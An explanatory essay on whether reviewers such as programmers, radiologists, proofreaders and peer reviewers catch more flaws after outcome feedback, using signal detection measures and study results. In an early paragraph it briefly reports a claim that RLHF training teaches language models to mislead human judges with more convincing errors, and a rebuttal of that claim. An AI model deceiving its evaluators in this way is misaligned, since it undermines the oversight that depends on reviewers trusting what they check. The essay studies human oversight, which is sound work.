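# Learning from feedback and the human ability to detect flaws

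## What does it mean to learn flaw detection from feedback?

Flaw detection is the task of inspecting an item a person or machine has produced and deciding whether something is wrong with it. Radiologists do this with mammograms, editors with page proofs, programmers with one another's code, and airport screeners with X-ray images of bags. Many people now do it with answers, programs and plans that AI systems write. All of these people are reviewers, who look at an item and either flag it or let it pass. They all miss flaws, and an obvious remedy is outcome feedback, which means telling a reviewer after a judgment whether the item really had a flaw. Researchers disagree about how much reviewers can learn this way, most visibly in research on AI output.

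The discouraging evidence comes from short experiments. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. Each of its ten items paired a short function with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating a condition the function's result must satisfy. The programmers rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect assertions, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to judge five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them in about an hour. Raw accuracy was generally lower on the three tasks with a planted error than on the two without, although the paper's adjusted statistical model suggests the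 opposite.

Some experiments set a tight clock as well. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, allowed three minutes for judging an AI model's answer to a question about a long passage, and the reviewers approved between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers. (The paper is better known for a further claim, that training a model on human approval makes its errors more convincing. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report major bugs in that training and found no support for the claim in the one experiment they corrected. The approval rates given here come from the model before the training.)

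Critics object more to the conclusions people draw from these numbers than to the numbers themselves. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined 74 studies of people working with AI, on tasks that range well beyond flaw detection. The typical study had one session, no practice, a median of 30 trials and no outcome feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite a survey by Lai and colleagues, in which only 6 of 124 studies of human-AI decisions offered such feedback, and an argument by Hullman and colleagues that in some experiments even an ideally rational participant could not identify the right response. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) objects that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last one session, so nobody can tell whether their effects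 persist. The literature review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only eleven works that followed an interaction beyond a single episode.

A person who has judged ten assertions without learning which ones were wrong has had little chance to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about a trained employee who has judged thousands and received feedback on them. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but it is not yet evidence that feedback would help. About two thirds of Kaufman and Murali's participants were professional developers, and neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy, though a person can program for years without ever judging an assertion and being told whether they were right.

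### Catching more flaws and telling them apart

In its simplest form, a review is a yes-or-no decision about an item that is either flawed or sound, so it can end in four ways. Flagging a flawed item is a catch, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass. Two percentages summarise a reviewer's record. The catch rate is the share of flawed items flagged (medicine calls it sensitivity, and psychology the hit rate), and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items flagged. Neither means much alone. For example, a reviewer who flags everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

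Signal detection theory, the standard tool in psychology for decisions of this kind, separates skill from readiness to flag. It assumes that every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for flawed and sound items overlap. The reviewer flags any item that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the decision threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold measure, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

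d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has the percentage p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(90%) is about 1.28. By symmetry, z(20%) is about −0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags flawed and sound items at the same rate. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag items, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

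A reviewer who catches 80% of flaws with a false alarm rate of 10% has a discrimination score (d′) of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. If the same reviewer later catches 90% of flaws but has a false alarm rate of 20%, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84, which is still 2.12. The reviewer has become readier to flag items but no better at telling flawed ones from sound ones. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to 2.56. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items, of which 100 are flawed.

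| Reviewer's record | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Flaws caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | +0.22 | 80 | 90 |
| Readier to flag | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 90 | 180 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Being readier to report flaws, on its own, adds ten catches and 90 false alarms. That may be worthwhile where a miss can kill somebody and a false alarm only means a second look. But a manager might get the same shift in threshold by telling staff to be stricter, without their learning anything about flaws.

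The distinction matters most where discrimination is poor. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected 49.0% of the incorrect assertions and 26.1% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6 and a c of about +0.33. These values are approximate because the percentages pool different people and items. If feedback had made the programmers suspicious enough to reject 90% of the incorrect assertions without changing their discrimination, they would also have rejected about 75% of the correct ones.

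A study that reports only a rising catch rate therefore leaves open what its reviewers learned. The rise may not even reflect learning, since reviewers miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare (the prevalence effect), and the proportion of flawed items can change between tests. The same problem arises in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which re-examines four studies of what people carry over from working with AI. In one of the four, a shared decision threshold might explain results that point in several directions, and the paper calls for separate measures of discrimination and threshold in diagnostic work. The formulas also assume two bell curves of equal width. When that assumption fails, d′ can change as the threshold moves, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight.

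### What feedback can change

Discrimination improves when a reviewer learns a cue that separates flawed items from sound ones. One function in Kaufman and Murali's set returns the elements that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it looks plausible but fails when a shared element occurs twice in the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who judged it recognised it as incorrect. A programmer who learns from that miss to try a list with duplicates can catch similar flaws without raising more false alarms. A programmer who learns only that AI-written assertions are often wrong will reject more of them, both flawed and sound, which shifts the threshold without improving discrimination.

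In practice the two are hard to distinguish. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round included one silent defect, an error that the supplied checks did not reveal. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. They resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. One participant, who had expected three successes and got two, said they suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on.

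Better checking is a likelier explanation than a change of threshold, because resolving a defect meant finding and repairing it, which suspicion alone cannot do. The share of attempts that included some checking beyond the compulsory test stayed at about 92% in both rounds, while the share in which the participant recognised the defect rose from 30.6% to 54.3%. It is unclear whether the feedback caused this improvement, because every participant saw the results, and practice with the task could explain some or all of the gain.

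Reviewers also need to know how accurate they are so they can decide when to look again or call in a colleague. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught more flaws, but feedback did not make them better at knowing when they had missed one. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect unresolved, and their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09.

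*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Daniel Kahneman's experience as a young man assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible predictive value, but he remained just as confident that he understood each new candidate.

Reviewers can learn from summary figures of that sort how often they are wrong, but not which items they got wrong. Outcome feedback on single items identifies the errors, but reviewers still have to work out the reasons for them. After a miss on the list function, a reviewer would learn only that the assertion was incorrect. With an explanation, the reviewer would also learn that the assertion counts duplicates. Berger and colleagues point to older research on judgment in which people improved further when they were directed to the few features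 that matter and shown how to use them. A training course that supplies both outcomes and explanations may work well, but its results cannot show which of the two caused the improvement.

The explanations that AI systems attach to their own output differ from feedback in that they reach the reviewer before the judgment and can be wrong. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, AI-written comments describing the assertions did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made the programmers more confident than having no comment did.

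### When experience teaches

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that to develop skilled intuition, people need an environment with valid cues, meaning stable relations between what they can observe and what later turns out to be true. They also need to learn those cues through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in neonatal intensive care have detected life-threatening infections before blood tests turned positive, because early signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock pickers have no such cues to learn, however long they practice, because any public sign of a future price would already have moved the price. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise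 in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under specifiable conditions.

A reviewer may meet those conditions for one kind of flaw but not for another. Auditors, for example, can be expert on accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and regard it as the norm. It is one reason to distrust a single catch rate for a person or a team. Another is that some flaws are much harder to resolve than others. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved one silent defect in 8% of attempts and another in 75%.

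People can learn the wrong lesson even from plentiful feedback. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His forecasts always came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. They explain such mistakes by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they later use what they have learned. The environment is kind if the cases in the two settings match, apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically. In a wicked environment, seeing more cases may not help.

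Their running example is a manager who hires by test score and never sees how the rejected low scorers would have performed. A reviewer has the same problem under selective feedback, when the truth comes out only for flagged items and nobody traces the flaws that passed. The pool of applicants may also change without the manager's knowledge, just as a new AI model or a new attacker may bring flaws unlike the old ones. The people the manager hires may do well because they get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is. Similarly, a reviewer's flags can look more accurate than they are if colleagues take a flag as proof of a flaw.

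People tend to assume that the cases they learned from resemble the cases they face now. Hogarth and colleagues add that it is unclear, even in principle, how someone should correct for cases they never saw. People can still learn when conditions change, provided they can infer the pattern of change from past experience, as they do with the seasons.

By these standards, the critics are right that a one-hour experiment without outcomes is a poor place to learn, but some jobs are not much better. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts whose feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", and whose experience is apt to make them overconfident. A reviewer who passes thousands of items a year and never learns which flaws they missed also gets very little feedback, so an experiment that withholds outcomes may match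 that reviewer's working conditions fairly closely.

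## Do radiologists who learn their outcomes find more cancers?

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer judge thousands of images a year but seldom hear about the cancers they missed. Cancer registries record those cancers, so researchers can link the registries to the original readings and count how many cancers each radiologist caught. This gives researchers a long record of how radiologists perform in their ordinary work, not only in experiments.

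A screening mammogram is a set of X-ray images of a woman who has no symptoms, usually two views of each breast. A radiologist looks for signs of cancer, such as a mass, tiny calcium deposits or a distortion in the tissue, and compares the images with any earlier ones. If something looks suspicious, the radiologist recalls the woman for more tests (the work-up), which is the equivalent of flagging an item. The work-up usually begins with extra X-ray views, often with an ultrasound scan. If the finding is still unclear, a doctor takes a tissue sample, or biopsy, and a pathologist examines it. A woman whose mammogram looks normal waits two years for her next screening in the Dutch programme and three in the British one.

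In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. European programmes generally use double reading, in which two readers judge the same images. If they disagree, some programmes recall the woman, while others ask a third reader to decide (arbitration).

Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, linked 651,671 screening mammograms, read by 96 American radiologists between 2002 and 2006, to cancer registries. About 5 in every 1,000 (3,101 in total) were followed by a breast cancer diagnosis within a year. On average, the radiologists recalled 85.3% of the women who had cancer and 9.1% of those who did not (false alarms). At those rates, a radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms recalls about 95 women, of whom 4 have cancer, and misses fewer than one cancer on average. Even a radiologist who learned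 every outcome would therefore get a lot of practice in recognising false alarms but very little in recognising misses.

### Experience mainly reduces false alarms

Researchers at the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries, studied 231 radiologists who read about 1.6 million screening mammograms between 1996 and 2005. Most radiologists learn mammography during their general training, but some also complete a fellowship, which is extra training in breast imaging. Among those without a fellowship, the odds of a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year during the first three years of practice, while the catch rate did not measurably change. Radiologists in their first year recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for those with three years' experience and 19 for those with 20 years'.

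This looks like better discrimination, since a stricter threshold alone would have reduced the catch rate along with the false alarms. It does not show whether experienced radiologists find more cancers. A new radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms a year sees only about five cancers, so a modest change in the catch rate would be hard to detect even in a large group.

Radiologists with a fellowship showed no learning curve and reached the desirable level in their first year. Perhaps they had already learned under supervision, where an expert can correct each reading. Fellowships may also attract people who are better at the task to begin with. The other radiologists improved with time in practice, but the records don't show why. In those years a radiologist hears the results of some biopsies, but also takes courses, talks to colleagues and sees many normal breasts.

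The same pattern appears when people with different amounts of practice read the same images. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) gave 28 radiologists in Spain 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. The 21 who routinely read mammograms caught 85% of the cancers, and the other seven caught 84%. But the routine readers raised false alarms on 34% of the healthy women, compared with 44% for the others. (Both false alarm rates are high because the researchers chose many images that had caused false alarms before.) *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* describes 15 Mexican radiographers, the technicians who take the X-rays, after six months of training in reading them. Their median catch rate on a difficult test set was 73.3%, comparable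 to that of American radiologists, but their median false alarm rate was 49.5%.

People seem to learn fairly quickly what cancer can look like, but take longer to learn what it does not look like. *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* (Tavakoli Taba, Hossain and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 17 radiologists, one of whom said that academic courses do not usually teach how to read normal cases. Practice on real screening images, nearly all of which are normal, may fill this gap.

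Beyond those early years, the number of mammograms a radiologist reads seems to matter less. Molins and colleagues found no significant difference between routine readers who read more than 5,000 a year and those who read fewer. *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (Barlow, Chi and colleagues, 2004) found no evidence that volume or experience was associated with better performance, and suggested that both might instead affect the threshold for recalling a woman. Its result on experience does not fit well with the learning curve. Even if volume does little by itself, radiologists might still improve by finding out what happened to the women they recalled.

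### Radiologists who work up their own recalls

When an American radiologist recalls a woman, a colleague may do the work-up. A radiologist who does it sees the extra images and may take part in the biopsy, and so learns the outcome soon after making the judgment. Buist and colleagues counted how many of his or her own recalls each radiologist worked up in a year and compared that number with the radiologist's screening results in the following year. The values in the last two columns of the table are approximate because the formulas for discrimination and threshold were applied to group averages.

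| Own recalls worked up per year | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Women recalled per cancer found | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 81.1% | 6.7% | 17.4 | 2.38 | +0.31 |
| 26–50 | 84.6% | 8.6% | 21.3 | 2.39 | +0.17 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 24.6 | 2.39 | +0.07 |

Radiologists who worked up more of their own recalls caught a larger share of cancers, but they also raised more false alarms. On these figures, the threshold for recalling a woman dropped steadily across the three groups as feedback increased, while discrimination, the ability to tell who had cancer, stayed practically identical. The extra cancers found may still be worth the extra false alarms for the women, as Buist and colleagues argue.

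However, the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms rose from 3.1 in the first group to 4.5 in the last, a much steeper increase than in the catch rate. The last group may have happened to screen women who had more cancer, or its extra recalls may have uncovered cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than a year. Cancers that stay hidden that long don't count as misses in these data, so radiologists who recall few women appear to catch a larger share of cancers than they do. If cancer was equally common among the women screened by the first and last groups, the first group caught only about 60% of it, and the groups differed in discrimination after all.

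The evidence is mixed. The women in the three groups were similar in age, family history and time since their last mammogram, which suggests that their cancer risk was similar too. But the invasive cancers found in the groups were also similar in size and stage, and cancers found only through extra recalls would probably be smaller and at an earlier stage. The threshold explanation fits the published rates better, but it is not certain.

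A larger problem is that this was not a trial, and cause and effect may run the other way. Radiologists who recall more women have more of their own recalls to work up. A radiologist who reads 1,500 mammograms has 105 women to follow at a recall rate of 7%, and 165 at 11%. Radiologists who habitually recall more women would then do more work-ups, find more cancers and raise more false alarms even if they learned nothing. Comparing one year's work-ups with the next year's results does not remove the problem if the habit persists.

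Buist and colleagues also counted all the work-ups each radiologist did, including those of women recalled by someone else, which is a measure less open to the objection. False alarms still rose significantly with the number of work-ups. The catch rate rose from 80.8% to 86.5%, but its association with work-ups was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. An earlier study they cite found that following the same woman from screening to diagnosis had no significant effect on the accuracy of radiologists' biopsy recommendations.

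Self-selection could also explain part of the pattern. Radiologists who did many work-ups tended to read more mammograms and spend more of their time on breast imaging. All five radiologists with a fellowship were in the group that did more than 50 work-ups. Radiologists with a special interest in breast cancer may both seek out work-ups and worry more about missing a case.

Molins and colleagues found nearly the reverse association. They classed a routine reader as having feedback if the reader's team had a protocol for following up every woman it recalled. After adjustment for experience and other factors, readers with feedback had 1.37 times the odds of correctly passing a healthy woman, and their catch rate was no different. This might be expected when feedback covers only recalled women, most of whom turn out to be healthy. But 18 of the 21 routine readers had such feedback, leaving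 only three for comparison. Before adjustment, the two groups' false alarm rates differed by only two percentage points, and the estimate for the catch rate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

### Courses with immediate answers

A randomised trial avoids the problem that some radiologists choose to seek feedback and others don't. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, had 119 radiologists read a test set of 109 mammograms and noted which findings the radiologists commonly missed or misread. The researchers used these errors to design a course of 40 cases, 18 of them cancers. One group took the course alone on a DVD. After each answer, the program showed whether it was right, displayed the image again with any important finding marked, and gave an expert's reasons for recalling or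 not recalling the woman. Another group studied the same cases in an eight-hour class with two experts. A control group took no course until the trial was over.

Nearly all the participants who took a course waited three to nine months before they received a new test set, with 110 mammograms and 15 cancers. The table shows averages for 101 of the 102 radiologists who finished the trial. A cancer counted as found only if the radiologist marked the right place on the image. The last column instead uses the consensus of three experts about which women needed a recall, which includes some findings that looked worrying but were not cancer.

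| Group | Radiologists | Catch rate, cancers | False alarm rate, women without cancer | Share of expert-recalled findings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD | 36 | 66.1% → 69.8% | 34.2% → 32.2% | 52.3% → 63.1% |
| Live class | 25 | 62.0% → 66.1% | 30.7% → 30.8% | 51.3% → 61.2% |
| Control | 40 | 65.5% → 65.8% | 35.9% → 32.5% | 54.4% → 61.4% |

After the DVD course, radiologists' odds of catching a finding that the experts would recall improved 1.34 times as much as the control group's, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Geller and colleagues found no clear improvement in the share of cancers caught. The DVD group's gain of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about half a cancer per radiologist on a test with 15.

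The trial's results on the quality of recalls were somewhat better. In the adjusted analysis, the odds that a recalled woman had cancer improved 1.81 times as much in the DVD group as in the control group. In the simple averages, though, the share of recalled women who had cancer rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, 2.2 percentage points in the DVD group and 2.1 in the control group. The live class's false alarm rate did not change, while the rate fell in the control group, which took no class, and the difference was significant after adjustment.

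The control group also improved, which complicates any conclusion about feedback. Every participant, including the controls, received a report comparing their first test results with those of the experts and their peers. The trial therefore compared answers and explanations with a summary of results, rather than with no feedback. Practice with the software may also have helped the controls, and some of them had started with a harder test. The trial had fewer than the 160 radiologists the researchers had planned for. Radiologists with a good reason for missing the live class were randomly reassigned to one of the other groups, so the live group may have fewer people with busy schedules.

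In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) focused on spiculated masses, which have thin lines radiating from them and which radiologists in Vietnam often missed. Twenty-five of these radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 22 with cancer. Nineteen of the cancers were spiculated masses. As soon as the radiologists finished the set, they saw which cases they had got wrong. They then read a second set of 60 with a wider mix of cancers.

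Between the two sets, the catch rate rose by 11.4% and detection of spiculated masses rose by 20.6%. These appear to be relative changes, not percentage points. Most of the gain on spiculated masses came from radiologists with less than two years' experience, who went from finding 38% of them to 53%. The more experienced radiologists went from 65% to 69%.

But specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly passed, fell by 18.5%, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%. An ROC curve plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that radiologists find a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Like d′, the area measures discrimination, so the drop means the radiologists had become worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. A related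 measure that also includes whether they marked the right location rose by 11%, so they may have learned where to look while becoming too suspicious overall.

Trieu and colleagues conclude that the training improved detection, but their design cannot firmly establish whether it did. The study had no control group, and the second set of cases was harder. Three quarters of its cancers were in dense breasts, where tumours are difficult to see, compared with about a third in the first set. The radiologists had also just learned that more than a third of the first set had cancer, which would make anyone more likely to recall patients. The course concentrated on missed masses and had no specially selected normal cases, which might have taught the radiologists to recall fewer healthy patients.

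Other courses have produced more encouraging results. Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* reports on a systematic review in which the catch rate on test sets improved in every study that measured it, and specificity improved in 75%. In actual screening, recall rates improved in 83% of the studies that reported them. The studies differed too much to show which kind of training worked best. Several of the older studies that Geller and colleagues describe were weak. One followed 12 radiologists from a single practice, with no control group, and another tested radiologists only on mammograms with abnormal findings. The one earlier randomised trial they mention, *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall* (Carney, Abraham and colleagues, 2012), offered a 90-minute internet course. Very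 few radiologists took part, and their recall rates in the clinic were no different from those of the controls afterwards.

It is also unclear how long any gain lasts. The National Academies' *Workshop Summary* lists this as a research need for both test sets and mentoring.

### Do test scores predict results in the clinic?

Most of these courses were evaluated with test sets, so their value depends on whether radiologists who score well also perform well at work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared test scores with clinical performance for 83 radiologists, using the test sets from Geller and colleagues' trial. The comparison used rank correlations, which are 1 if the radiologists rank in the same order on the test and in the clinic, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

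On test sets with 15 cancers that were hard to see, the correlation between test and screening performance was 0.46 for the catch rate and 0.24 for specificity. On sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero for both. The sets with 15 cancers resembled screening more closely and predicted screening performance better, but would still be a poor basis for deciding which radiologists need help. Earlier studies that Miglioretti and colleagues review had similar but inconsistent results. In one, test and clinical results correlated moderately for specificity and not at all for the catch rate. Another found moderate correlations for several measures but none for specificity on the test.

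The correlation is weak partly because the clinical figures are based on so few cancers. The average radiologist in the main comparison had read the mammograms of only 26 women with cancer in three years, and some had read just 10. With 10 cancers, one extra detection raises the detection rate by ten percentage points. A test could therefore measure skill quite well and still correlate poorly with these figures. Test results agree better with clinical reporting when radiologists are assessed as a group. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement at the group level, provided the test included each woman's earlier images.

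Even a strong correlation between test scores and performance at work would not show that training that raises a radiologist's score also makes that radiologist better at work. A direct check would measure the trained radiologists' performance in the clinic. Geller and colleagues planned to do this for recall rates, and expected to wait several years for the registry data they needed to calculate catch rates.

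### A second reader helps at once

Double reading is a more dependable way to find more cancers, and it does not require radiologists to learn. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screening mammograms in the south of the Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists, each reading at least 10,000 mammograms a year, worked in pairs without seeing each other's opinions. There was no arbitration, so the programme recalled every woman either reader flagged.

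The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers flagged another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The other 530 were false alarms, which raised the false-alarm rate from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000 women. The second readers raised about six false alarms for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers.

By the end of follow-up, doctors knew of 866 cancers in these women, including those that surfaced between screenings. The first readers alone had caught 71% of them, and the pairs had caught 81%. These rates give a d′ of roughly 2.5 for the first readers and 2.8 for the pairs. So the pairs were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue and did not just have a lower threshold. The second reader noticed things the first had missed.

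The benefit of a second reader may be smaller than it appears. Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may read differently when they know a colleague will look at the same images. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader found, 59% were of the lowest grade, against 40% of those that the first reader found, and some small, slow cancers would never have harmed the woman. The rule for settling disagreements also matters. Coolen and colleagues cite work by Posso and colleagues in a programme that used consensus and arbitration, where double reading found about as many cancers as single reading.

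### Does disagreement teach the readers?

Double reading could also serve as feedback. A radiologist who passes a mammogram that a colleague flags may learn from the work-up, within weeks, that the woman has cancer. With single reading, radiologists almost never learn of a miss so soon. In the Dutch data, first readers had 82 such chances to learn over 18 months, or about six for each of the 13 radiologists. The second readers must have missed some cancers that the first had flagged, which would add to the number. Even so, these chances are few for people who read 10,000 mammograms a year, and they only help if the programme tells radiologists what they missed.

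Much of the evidence that readers learn this way comes from their own accounts. The radiologists whom Tavakoli Taba and colleagues interviewed regarded double reading and arbitration as good feedback on their performance. They also valued the monthly lists of biopsy results and the clinics where they examined recalled women in person. One said, "I think the feedback is a critical part of the learning process". These radiologists are experienced and may well be right, but people are not always good judges of what has made them better. The researchers recruited the radiologists at a professional conference and did not measure whether their reading had improved.

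A colleague's disagreement also differs from an outcome because the colleague may be wrong. If the arbiter then decides against a recall, neither reader will soon find out who was right. A reader who treats the colleague's view as the truth could learn to share the colleague's blind spots.

Data from Scotland suggest that this worry is realistic. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 screenings in a service where 11 readers worked in changing pairs. The second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion, and a third reader arbitrated when they disagreed. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. The correlation between agreement and the second reader's years of experience minus the first's was about −0.4.

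The records do not show when a second reader looked at the first opinion, so the influence is only a plausible inference. Relying on a senior colleague did no visible harm, since pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, and they sent fewer cases to the arbiter. But the study left out cancers that surfaced between screenings, and results varied widely for pairs with few shared cases, so it could have missed a moderate drop in the number of cancers found.

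De Vries and colleagues propose that newly qualified readers could start as second readers who see the first reader's opinion, which would give them an extra chance to learn. But a junior reader who sees that opinion first has less reason to form their own judgment, and without one they can't find out that they were wrong. The pair also loses some of the independence that makes a second reader useful.

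The Australian screening programme trains new radiologists in a way that avoids this. They read 2,000 mammograms under normal conditions before they may report on their own. They judge each case before hearing another opinion, and a senior radiologist then goes through the cases with them, pointing out missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. The interviewed radiologists who worked for the programme thought highly of this training. To test whether it works better, a trial could train some new readers this way and others as second readers who see the first reader's opinion, then compare how well each group reads alone.

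## Do proofreaders, peer reviewers and code inspectors improve with feedback?

The work of proofreaders, peer reviewers and code inspectors is closer to reviewing AI-written text and code than a radiologist's is, because they deal with flaws in what the words or the code mean. Such a flaw may look entirely normal, whereas a tumour on a mammogram looks at least slightly different from healthy tissue.

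A single paper or program may contain many flaws, and researchers usually report how many a reviewer found. They seldom count false alarms, partly because it is hard to say when a criticism of a paper is wrong. Most studies of these tasks therefore cannot show whether a reviewer who finds more flaws has become better at telling flaws from sound work or only more willing to criticise.

### Proofreaders miss errors they understand

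A reader can recognise a misspelling such as "studnet" from the word alone, but can recognise an error of sense only by working out what the sentence should mean. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, give the example "The best part of student like is socializing", in which every word is spelled correctly. Detecting the two kinds of error seems to require partly different abilities. Older adults find spelling errors about as well as younger adults, but they miss more errors of grammar and meaning, especially in difficult passages.

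Daneman and Stainton tested whether people are worse at proofreading their own writing than other people's. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later they proofread their own essay, a stranger's essay that they had already read in an error-free version, or a stranger's essay that was new to them. Compared with participants who proofread a new essay, those who proofread their own found fewer errors, and those who had already read the essay found more. A second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, suggested that people overlook errors in their own writing because they know it extremely well rather than because they wrote it.

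In Levy's experiments, published from 1983 under the title *Proofreading familiar text*, people detected errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. Perhaps a reader who has seen a text once can follow it with less effort and has more attention left for checking. But a writer with a fresh draft can predict nearly every word, and may see the intended word instead of the one on the page. This would fit *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016), in which people caught fewer errors in words that the context made predictable.

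Misses of this kind are hard to fix with feedback. The student who wrote "student like" recognizes the error as soon as someone points it out, so outcome feedback would teach that student nothing about English. At most, it might teach them to read their drafts more slowly or ask someone else to check them.

Feedback could at least correct people's impression of how thorough they have been. In *Metacognition and proofreading* (2016), Hargis, Yue and colleagues asked younger and older adults to predict what percentage of the errors in a passage they would find, and then to estimate what percentage they had found. Both age groups were overconfident.

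Researchers know little about whether feedback helps proofreaders find more errors. They have run very few experiments in which proofreaders learned what they had missed and then checked a new text. Most research on proofreading uses the task to study how people read, not to improve their proofreading.

### Training peer reviewers to find planted errors

Peer reviewers are researchers who check a paper in their field for problems and advise a journal's editor whether to publish it. The evidence on this task is better because medical journals have run randomised trials on their own reviewers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which summarises several controlled trials, reports that reviewers find between a quarter and a third of planted errors or weaknesses.

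The largest trial of training took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, disguised three published reports of randomised trials and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They sent the first paper to 609 reviewers, who knew it was part of a study. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a clinical trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a control group received no training. Reviewers were sent the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months after that.

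On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. The table shows their results on the other two papers.

| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found roughly one more error than the controls. On the third, the advantage had shrunk to between 0.5 and 0.7 of an error and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, so Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent. Both trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the controls improved more, which narrowed the gap. These changes are hard to interpret because the papers may have differed in difficulty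 and the reviewers who dropped out had found fewer errors at the start.

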